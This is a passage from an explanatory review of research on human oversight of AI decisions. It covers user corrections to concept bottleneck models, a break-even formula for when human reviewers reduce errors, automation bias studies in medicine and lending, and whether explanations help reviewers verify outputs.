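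Simulations are still useful. *REC-CBM* (2026), which grades open-ended answers using a list of criteria, found that accurate corrections improved the grades and wrong or random ones made them worse, which confirms that the final grade depends on the criteria. It also found that the first few corrections brought most of the benefit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) accordingly limits how many concepts the simulated person may correct, and notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people look at. Only an experiment with people can show whether they would find the right concepts and cases.

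Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two such experiments with 705 participants in total. In the first, 363 people sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent, some with help from a model that was right in eight cases out of ten. People without help were right 76% of the time, and those who saw only the model's answer were right 81% of the time. Those who also saw its concepts reached 83%, as did those who could change the concepts, but neither group did significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Seeing the concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

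In the second experiment, 342 people had to tell apart two species of sparrow. From both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that letting people change concepts can improve on unaided judgment and on an unexplained answer, provided the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use the controls. They had limited the models to six concepts to avoid overloading people, compared with 112 in the original bird model.

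*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that about half of the changes experts made with the controls corrected errors and the other half adjusted features. The experts made fewer changes over time, apparently because they had learned how the model behaved. If so, much of the benefit is a better understanding of the model, which people can keep after they stop intervening.

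### Substitutes for people

Lage and colleagues conclude that making models interpretable to people will always require user studies. They base this partly on simulations in which the computer optimised one formal measure of size while another stood in for human judgment. The two measures sometimes ranked models very differently. They also found that the right measure, computed on a small sample of cases, could do better than the wrong measure computed precisely. This is a good reason to ask a few people instead of trusting an arbitrary formula.

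Their experiment with real people supports a narrower conclusion, though. The participants ended up with models that a formal measure would also have chosen, and their response times were similar. People contributed evidence about which measure suited which task. Developers may need to gather this evidence again when the task or the users change, but people don't have to take part in every search.

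Language models can also replace some of the people. Label-free concept bottleneck models use concepts listed by a language model and need no human concept labels. Other models are now compared against them. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that simulated corrections fixed 19% more misclassified images in its own model than in a label-free one. This compares two model designs, so it does not show whether concepts chosen by people would have worked better.

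A lender that used a language model in this way should still have somebody read the list of concepts, because "lives in a poor district" may well predict missed payments even though the lender may have good reasons not to use it. Reading the list once takes an afternoon, while labelling hundreds of thousands of examples can take months.

### Wrong corrections and missing concepts

Human input can also make a model worse. Suppose the fruit picker's income really has collapsed because the farm has closed. The officer's correction still raises the model's estimated probability of repayment to 65%, and the lender grants a loan it should have refused. The model cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Geissler and colleagues warn of the same problem in training, where a model learns from a participant's guess as if it were true and a small group of users can pass on its biases. Teso,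 Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, likewise caution that uninformed feedback wastes effort and can damage the model. They recommend that people see faithful explanations before giving feedback and be able to undo their changes easily.

Because people may mark features imprecisely, Ross and colleagues penalise the marked features instead of removing them. This only partly protects against mistakes. In their coloured images, either of two rules gave the right answer. When they marked the features behind the rule that was easier to learn, accuracy was lower until the network had seen enough examples. A credit officer who bans a good predictor could do similar damage.

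Another difficulty arises when a model uses patterns that people have no word for. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that marks are hard to specify when single features, such as pixels, mean nothing to the user. A concept bottleneck avoids this by making the model predict from named concepts, but it loses any information those concepts leave out. This is probably one reason the bird model that learned its concepts separately made more errors. The jointly trained model did better because it could adapt its concepts to the task, but the adapted concepts may no longer mean quite what their names suggest.

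Researchers call this leakage. In the lender's model, the value 0.9 for "income has collapsed" might also carry information about the applicant's type of employer. An officer who overwrites it with a correct 0 or 1 erases that information, and the prediction can get worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated corrections. Some jointly trained models lost accuracy partway through as more concepts were replaced with their true values, which the paper attributes to leakage. Models trained to limit the extra information improved steadily. As a model relies more on information people cannot name, its named concepts explain less and human corrections become less reliable.

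### How giving feedback affects trust

Asking users for corrections may also lower their opinion of the system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), 153 people checked 90 images in which a program had supposedly located human faces. Some only judged whether each result was correct. Others also redrew the program's boxes around the faces and were told the program would learn from this. The people who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers suspected this was because correcting errors makes them easier to remember.

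Six years later, the same team qualified this result in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They first repeated the face task with 107 people, reusing part of the earlier data, this time separating the work of redrawing boxes from the belief that the program was learning. The belief made no difference, but people who redrew boxes were more inclined to think that the program had got worse over time. The team also states in the abstract that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. However, the experiment's tests showed no significant effect on trust, and the effect on perceived accuracy fell just short of significance.

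Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's answers, and some also revised its list of the five most relevant words. Neither kind of feedback affected trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because a face is either present or not, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so revising the list feels less like correcting a program's mistakes. This is plausible but untested, since they never varied subjectivity on its own and the text program also differed in giving explanations.

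In all three experiments the program was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned from feedback. Yet participants thought its accuracy was falling in the face task and rising in the text tasks. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether their feedback has improved a model, so developers who ask for feedback need to measure its effect separately.

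## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems

The usual argument for keeping people involved once a model is in use is that AI systems make mistakes and somebody has to catch them. The argument has four premises.

1. AI systems make errors.
2. A reviewer, the person who checks individual outputs, can tell when an output is wrong.
3. The reviewer will then act.
4. The errors that reviewers correct outweigh the correct outputs that they override by mistake.

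Nobody disputes premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are partly true, since reviewers in most experiments catch some errors and miss many others. Premise 4 is weakest when the AI is accurate, because the reviewer then has few errors to fix and many chances to replace a correct output with a wrong one.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can achieve it only under four conditions.

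The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference. A credit officer lacks it if the button for reversing a refusal doesn't work, or if head office routinely ignores reversals. The person also needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. The officer must know roughly what the model is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control means that the officer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Somebody who has not slept lacks it, as does somebody whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. The last condition is fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overturns high rankings for applicants of colour. The oversight is ineffective even though this person has power, knowledge and self-control.

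Premise 2 depends on epistemic access and also on self-control, because an inattentive officer won't notice much. Premise 3 depends on causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. None of the conditions settles premise 4. Sterz and colleagues ask only for "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave the word vague, because different settings require different amounts. How much is sufficient depends partly on the AI, since an officer may know enough to improve on a crude scoring model but not on a good one.

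### The break-even point

A short calculation makes premise 4 more precise. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

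Review reduces the number of errors only if this is smaller than e, which is the case when

d / f > (1 − e) / e

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of correct ones, so d/f is 12. The table gives the results for AI systems of different quality.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | d/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 9 |
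| 5% | 6.75% | 19 |
| 2% | 5.7% | 49 |

The same reviewer, performing equally well in both cases, cuts a poor system's errors by two fifths but nearly triples a good system's errors. This reviewer reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 7.7%.

The formula slightly overstates how well reviewers perform, because it assumes that a reviewer who overrides a wrong output replaces it with the right one. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can replace it with another wrong one.

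An officer who approves everything without looking corrects none of the system's errors and overturns none of its correct decisions, so the error rate stays the same. This wastes the officer's time and may give everyone else false confidence. A conscientious officer who decides every case on their own judgment, but is right less often than the model, makes an accurate system worse.

Mistakes also differ in what they cost. If a missed error costs c times as much as a wrongful override, review reduces the total cost when

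d / f > (1 − e) / (c × e)

Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI system reads head scans and is wrong 2% of the time, that each error is a missed bleed, and that each wrongful override leads only to an unnecessary second scan. In 1,000 scans, the AI misses 20 bleeds. Review by the same person reduces this to 8, but 49 patients have an unnecessary second scan. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, review reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 200 second scans to 80 + 49 = 129, and it is worthwhile as long as the reviewer's time costs less than 71 second scans. If a missed bleed is only twice as bad, review increases the harm from 40 to 65. Review by this person reduces the total harm only if a missed error is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful override.

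The reviewer can also do more harm than good if a wrongful override is worse than a missed error. At an AI error rate of 10%, this happens once a wrongful override is more than about one and a third times as harmful as a missed error. Whether high stakes justify review therefore depends on which mistake is worse.

### Whether reviewers notice

The calculation treats d as fixed, but d probably falls as the AI improves because of automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine too readily. This bias lowers d through two kinds of error, a standard division cited in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation.

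Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely when a system is reliable, because it is rational to pay attention to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A better AI therefore raises the ratio a reviewer has to reach and also makes it harder to reach.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists were told an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so a radiologist who followed every suggestion would have scored 70% on those 40. The last column of the table weights the study's figures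 by the number of correct and wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped a great deal, as expected if epistemic access matters. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, and they were only about one point more accurate than the suggestions alone. Inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they rejected correct ones. The supposed AI was also wrong 30% of the time, and an AI that inaccurate is easy to improve on.

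*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens when a good system breaks down. In the experiment, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to become less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further hint that something had failed.

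The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They must have resisted some of the wrong recommendations, since anyone who followed the AI throughout would have scored zero in the last block. But from the second block on, they were less accurate with the AI than physicians were when they judged the same recordings before seeing its answer.

The first block counts just as strongly against the argument. The AI was right nine times out of ten and the physicians only eight, so their involvement roughly doubled the error rate. The formula can be used to estimate how often they overrode correct outputs. Every output in the last block was wrong, so the 58% is also the share of errors they caught. If they caught errors at the same rate in the first block, they must have overridden about 16% of the correct outputs there. That gives a d/f of 3.6, when they needed 9. Even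 if they caught no errors in the first block, they must have overridden more than 9% of the correct outputs.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the share rose to 37.5%. When there are only two possible answers, a system that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, but only to someone who notices the pattern and chooses the opposite answer.

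Half of the physicians had to record their own judgment before they saw the AI's. Many researchers recommend this step, which they call cognitive forcing, because it should stop people from basing their judgment on the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. In the last block, however, the final answers of the physicians who judged first were 52% accurate, barely better than chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The accuracy of the first judgments had not fallen significantly over the four blocks, so these physicians were giving up correct answers after the AI contradicted them.

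Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own judgments did fall earlier than their trust in the system. If this explanation is right, they had much of the knowledge that premise 2 requires but did not rely on it.

The experiment was small, and real systems rarely fail so badly within 40 cases. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results, and none had been trained to look for malfunctions. The finding about judging first comes mainly from one block of ten recordings with an artificial fault, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

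Training reviewers in the general weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to ensure that they catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. The physicians knew that language models make mistakes, but knowing this isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong.

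Reviewers may struggle to learn from experience which outputs to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with practising physicians and an AI system that classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The classifications were wrong, since the treatment worked equally well in both groups. The physicians treated patients one at a time and saw each result, so they had enough information to discover the error, but they struggled to do so.

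A randomised crossover study of knee scans looks more favourable. Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to check 200 knees for a torn ligament, with and without an AI system. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, the AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the same study as finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made when using the AI.

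The two figures are consistent. Clinicians using the AI were wrong in 3.6% of cases, and automation bias caused 45.5% of those errors, or about 1.6% of all cases. The AI's help prevented many more errors than that, so a hospital should prefer clinicians with this AI to clinicians without it. But this comparison doesn't show whether the clinicians add anything as reviewers, which depends on whether they are more accurate with the AI than the AI is alone.

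### Whether reviewers act

A reviewer who suspects an error may still let it pass. The most relevant study for the lender is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair, others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals followed both about equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

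Part of the explanation may be that unfairness is hard to see in a single case. If a model refuses a woman with a modest income, the officer cannot tell from her file that it would have approved a man with the same income. Finding the pattern requires comparing many files, but the officer sees them one at a time. In follow-up interviews, participants also said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is a problem of intentions. Their own biases affected their decisions too, even among those who had the fair system, so an override can introduce unfairness as well as remove it.

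Baum and Laux warn about this double role. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a manager who has to invite the best candidates may be able to correct unfairness in the AI's ranking but not want to, because it could mean inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

Holding reviewers accountable may help, since people who expect to justify a decision tend to take more care over it, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire. If an officer has to file a report after each override but not after each approval, approving is the safer choice whenever the officer's doubts are hard to put into words. Malpractice law may similarly give doctors a reason to go along with an AI they believe is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that such doctors could be more likely to lose a lawsuit.

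These incentives are easier to change than reviewers' attention or knowledge. For example, a lender could ask reviewers for a written reason when they override the model and in a random sample of cases where they agree with it, so that agreeing is no longer a sure way to avoid paperwork.

### The ironies of automation

Most of these difficulties are older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analysed what happens to the operators of industrial plants and aircraft when a computer takes over most of their work. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people with the tasks the designers could not automate. The operator's remaining job is mainly to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

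People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The computer is also used because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to judge whether those decisions are correct. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, the person can at best check whether the result looks plausible.

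Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which operators lose without practice. An operator who has only watched for a year will be out of practice when the system fails, and the failure is likely to come in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training people.

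Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult goals of oversight: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detecting its individual errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. Loss of skill threatens all three, but almost all the evidence so far is about how well people work without the AI, which matters most for taking over.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems point out possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) recounts a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The detection rate for precancerous growths fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers could not show that AI caused the drop, because the patients or the workload may also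 have changed, and clinics that use AI for some patients may not choose those patients at random.

A Norwegian study from 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in how well they performed unaided. It covered more examinations than the Polish study, but 13 doctors is a small group. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) concludes that findings like the Polish one justify monitoring but do not establish how frequent, large or lasting the harm is in routine practice. That seems right, since Bainbridge's reasoning makes some loss of skill plausible wherever people stop practising, but nobody has measured the loss well enough to say how large it is.

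What people do while the AI is running also matters. A doctor who examines the bowel with AI prompts is still doing the examination, whereas a credit officer who only reads scores has stopped assessing applicants, so it would be no surprise if the officer lost more skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people judge each case before seeing the AI's output might preserve their skills, though this would take longer. This would be a reason to keep the step even if it doesn't make the immediate decisions more accurate.

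### Where people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. It compared how well people performed when working with an AI to how well people and the AI each performed alone.

On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that knew whether its people or its AI performed better would usually have done best to leave the work to that one.

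Results varied widely around this average. The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, but it tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer, whereas people who can barely recognise a fake review have no good way to decide which of the AI's answers to overrule.

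This pattern is the main empirical problem for the error-correction argument. Review works best where the AI is worse than the reviewer. Using AI in such cases can still make sense, because it can save time and a mediocre model with a good reviewer can cost less than a good reviewer working alone. But the argument is weakest where AI outperforms an organisation's staff, which is where organisations most want to use it. The experiments predate the strongest current models, so AI probably now outperforms staff on a larger share of tasks.

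Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creation. Reviewing is a decision task, and a reviewer who has to say yes or no can only accept or replace the whole answer, while somebody editing an AI's draft can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the bad ones.

Medical results are similar. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians and the AI. Life reports a trial in which 70 American doctors worked on written cases. Those who used conventional sources averaged 75%, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion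 averaged 82%. As in the experiment with heart sounds, doctors gained no visible advantage from forming their own view first.

The largest benefits in *Augmentation or erosion?* come from screening, where AI assistance increased detection in both mammography and colonoscopy. In mammography it also reduced the reading workload without worsening the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Nobody has yet reported the effects on deaths or overdiagnosis. Advocates of human involvement can fairly cite these gains, but they come from comparisons with people who had no AI, so they support giving AI to radiologists more directly than they support having radiologists check an AI that could work alone. A JAMA article, summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), raises the possibility that supervision by physicians sometimes lowers accuracy.

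How the work is divided between person and model can affect accuracy. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the model offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without human review. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose freely. This is a form of selective review, because people handle only the cases where the model is uncertain, and restricting their choices prevents many bad overrides. In the formula, the design raises d and lowers f.

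Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that in most of the experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions were right, so they had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies with feedback, and explanations of the AI's outputs were associated with better results only where people also got feedback. The paper calls the difference tentative, because the studies differed in many other ways and few have varied feedback alone. The physicians in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues got feedback after every patient and still found it hard to unlearn the AI's classification, so feedback is unlikely to be sufficient.

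The objection to the pessimistic findings is still reasonable, because a participant who spends an hour with an unfamiliar system is in a very different position from a radiologist who has used one for years and hears about the biopsies. Whether reviewers get such feedback depends on the job. The credit officer gets it only for the applicants she approves. If she approves someone the model would have refused, the repayments will eventually show whether she was right, but if she refuses someone the model would have approved, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. She can learn to avoid wrongly overriding the model's refusals, but may go on wrongly overriding its approvals for her whole career, and the lender cannot calculate her f from its own records.

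## Whether explanations make reviewers better

Most experiments have not supported the idea that showing reviewers a system's reasons helps them tell which outputs are wrong. This idea is the main link between interpretability and oversight. For example, a credit officer who sees why the model refused an applicant should be able to reverse the refusal if the grounds are silly and otherwise let it stand. Explanations have helped mainly where reviewers could use them to check the answer with much less effort than working it out themselves.

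### A transparent model and an odd apartment

Across four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*). The model was a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which every version predicted the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

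In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so by that common test it was the most interpretable version. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people followed those of the eight-feature model whose formula was hidden. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model's price.

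The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, and its prediction was unreasonably high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

The result held with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there would be a model. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the formula did worse again, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, because people busy with the numbers in a formula may not look properly at the apartment. The participants were online workers, so estate agents might do better. The model was also very simple, but one would expect transparency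 to help most with a simple model.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Anything that makes people agree more often with a more accurate adviser will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they haven't understood. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised in several earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%.

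Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 online workers. In judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not change accuracy significantly (88%). On this task and on logic questions from a law school admission test, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

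The break-even calculation for reviewers shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the AI is wrong 16% of the time, as in the beer task, and a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of correct ones. The error rate after review is 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.05, or 10.6%. Now suppose an explanation makes the reviewer more trusting, so that she corrects only 50% of wrong outputs but overrides only 3% of correct ones. The error rate barely changes, to 10.5%, but the share of all cases in which she misses an AI error rises from 6.4% to 8%.

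Book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were on reviews that most people got right unaided. Bansal and colleagues think participants who saw such obvious mistakes may have learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried explanations that argued for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People became less inclined to follow the AI in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because people who doubted the AI's answer couldn't always find the right one themselves.

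### Slowing people down

Perhaps the explanations were good enough, but people didn't think about them. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also suggested replacements and gave the flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction for each.

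Some participants saw all this at once. Others were given one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or decide for themselves first. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

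Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, and it reduced the share of wrong suggestions they accepted from 64% to 48%. But people without any AI did much better on the same questions. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy, so these participants must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. Together with the heart-sound trial, in which physicians did no better by judging first, this suggests that slowing people down is at best a partial solution. People may also dislike it, since the participants who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

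In this experiment, the explanation contained a clue to the AI's errors. Every error came from overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that, for example, the rice was missing. The flavour scores did not help reveal such omissions.

### When checking costs less than doing

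Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat accepting bad advice as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. They suspect this was true of most earlier experiments.

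In one study, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit it chose, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium-sized mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the path as without it. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), they accepted fewer with the path. Written directions for the same path were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

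In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Fifteen is a small group. More importantly, a program that can tell where its path crosses a wall could reject the path without a reviewer.

By the same reasoning, a lender can set a rough limit on how long a check may take. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases and catching an error saves the lender $200. Checking a file is then worth at most 0.05 × $200 = $10, or 20 minutes of an officer who earns $30 an hour. If she needs 40 minutes to assess an application from scratch, doing so for every file isn't worthwhile, but checking every file can be if an explanation lets her find the error in two minutes. At an error rate of 1% the limit falls to four minutes, so explanations must be quicker to check when the model is more accurate. The officer may also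 stop well short of the limit, because the lender saves the $200 while she falls behind with her queue.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the cases where explanations help to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are very hard to find but quick to check. Knowing how the AI reasoned usually isn't enough to tell whether it was right.

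Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer and whether people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 cases, the combination did not outperform both. In three it did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation seemed to make the difference, and these were the only five in which it allowed people to verify the answer. This match is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld were sorting studies whose results had already appeared, and "allows verification" is a matter of degree. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

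Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia containing that fact, the reader doesn't need to check further. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader learns which words influenced the AI but not that the review ends in disappointment. Fok and Weld call this kind of error plausible but wrong. An AI may also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a reviewer who rejects the reason may reject the answer too. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from the beginning and has saved no time.

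Verification can also be one-sided. A path that runs into a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but not that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, though nobody had tested this.

### The refused applicant

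Suppose the lender's model reads an applicant's documents, estimates her chance of repaying and refuses the loan. One explanation is a list of weights: income −1.8, short credit history −0.6, existing debts −0.3. The officer learns that low income was the main reason, finds that sensible and lets the refusal stand.

Another kind of explanation shows where an input came from, such as "monthly income $420, from line 3 of the payslip" next to an image of that line. The payslip shows $4,200. The officer sees the mistake in a few seconds, without knowing how the model weighs income. The list of weights was perfectly faithful to the model but gave her no hint of the mistake.

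The pointer has limits of its own, because a bad refusal can have other causes.

| Cause of the bad refusal | What the officer learns from the weights | What she learns from the pointer |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the payslip | Income counted heavily, which looks reasonable | The figure is wrong |
| The model treats a seasonal worker's winter as financial trouble | Possibly that something is off, if she knows the trade | The figure is right, which may reassure her wrongly |
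| The applicant would have repaid against the odds | Nothing | Nothing |

An explanation of the model's reasoning can help in the case shown in the middle row. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung. Such obvious flaws do occur, but Fok and Weld think most bad decisions come with credible reasons.

Nothing can help in the last row. Two applicants with identical files may get identical recommendations, yet one repays and the other defaults. Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, an officer who treats both applicants alike relies appropriately on the model for one and inappropriately for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her by whether she follows the model when it can be expected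 to do better than she would. This seems the fairer test for lending, and it also means that much of what a credit officer reviews cannot be verified at the time.

### Does it matter if the explanation is true to the model?

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with an argument that may still prove the answer right. The payslip pointer would have been just as useful if the model had produced it after making its decision.

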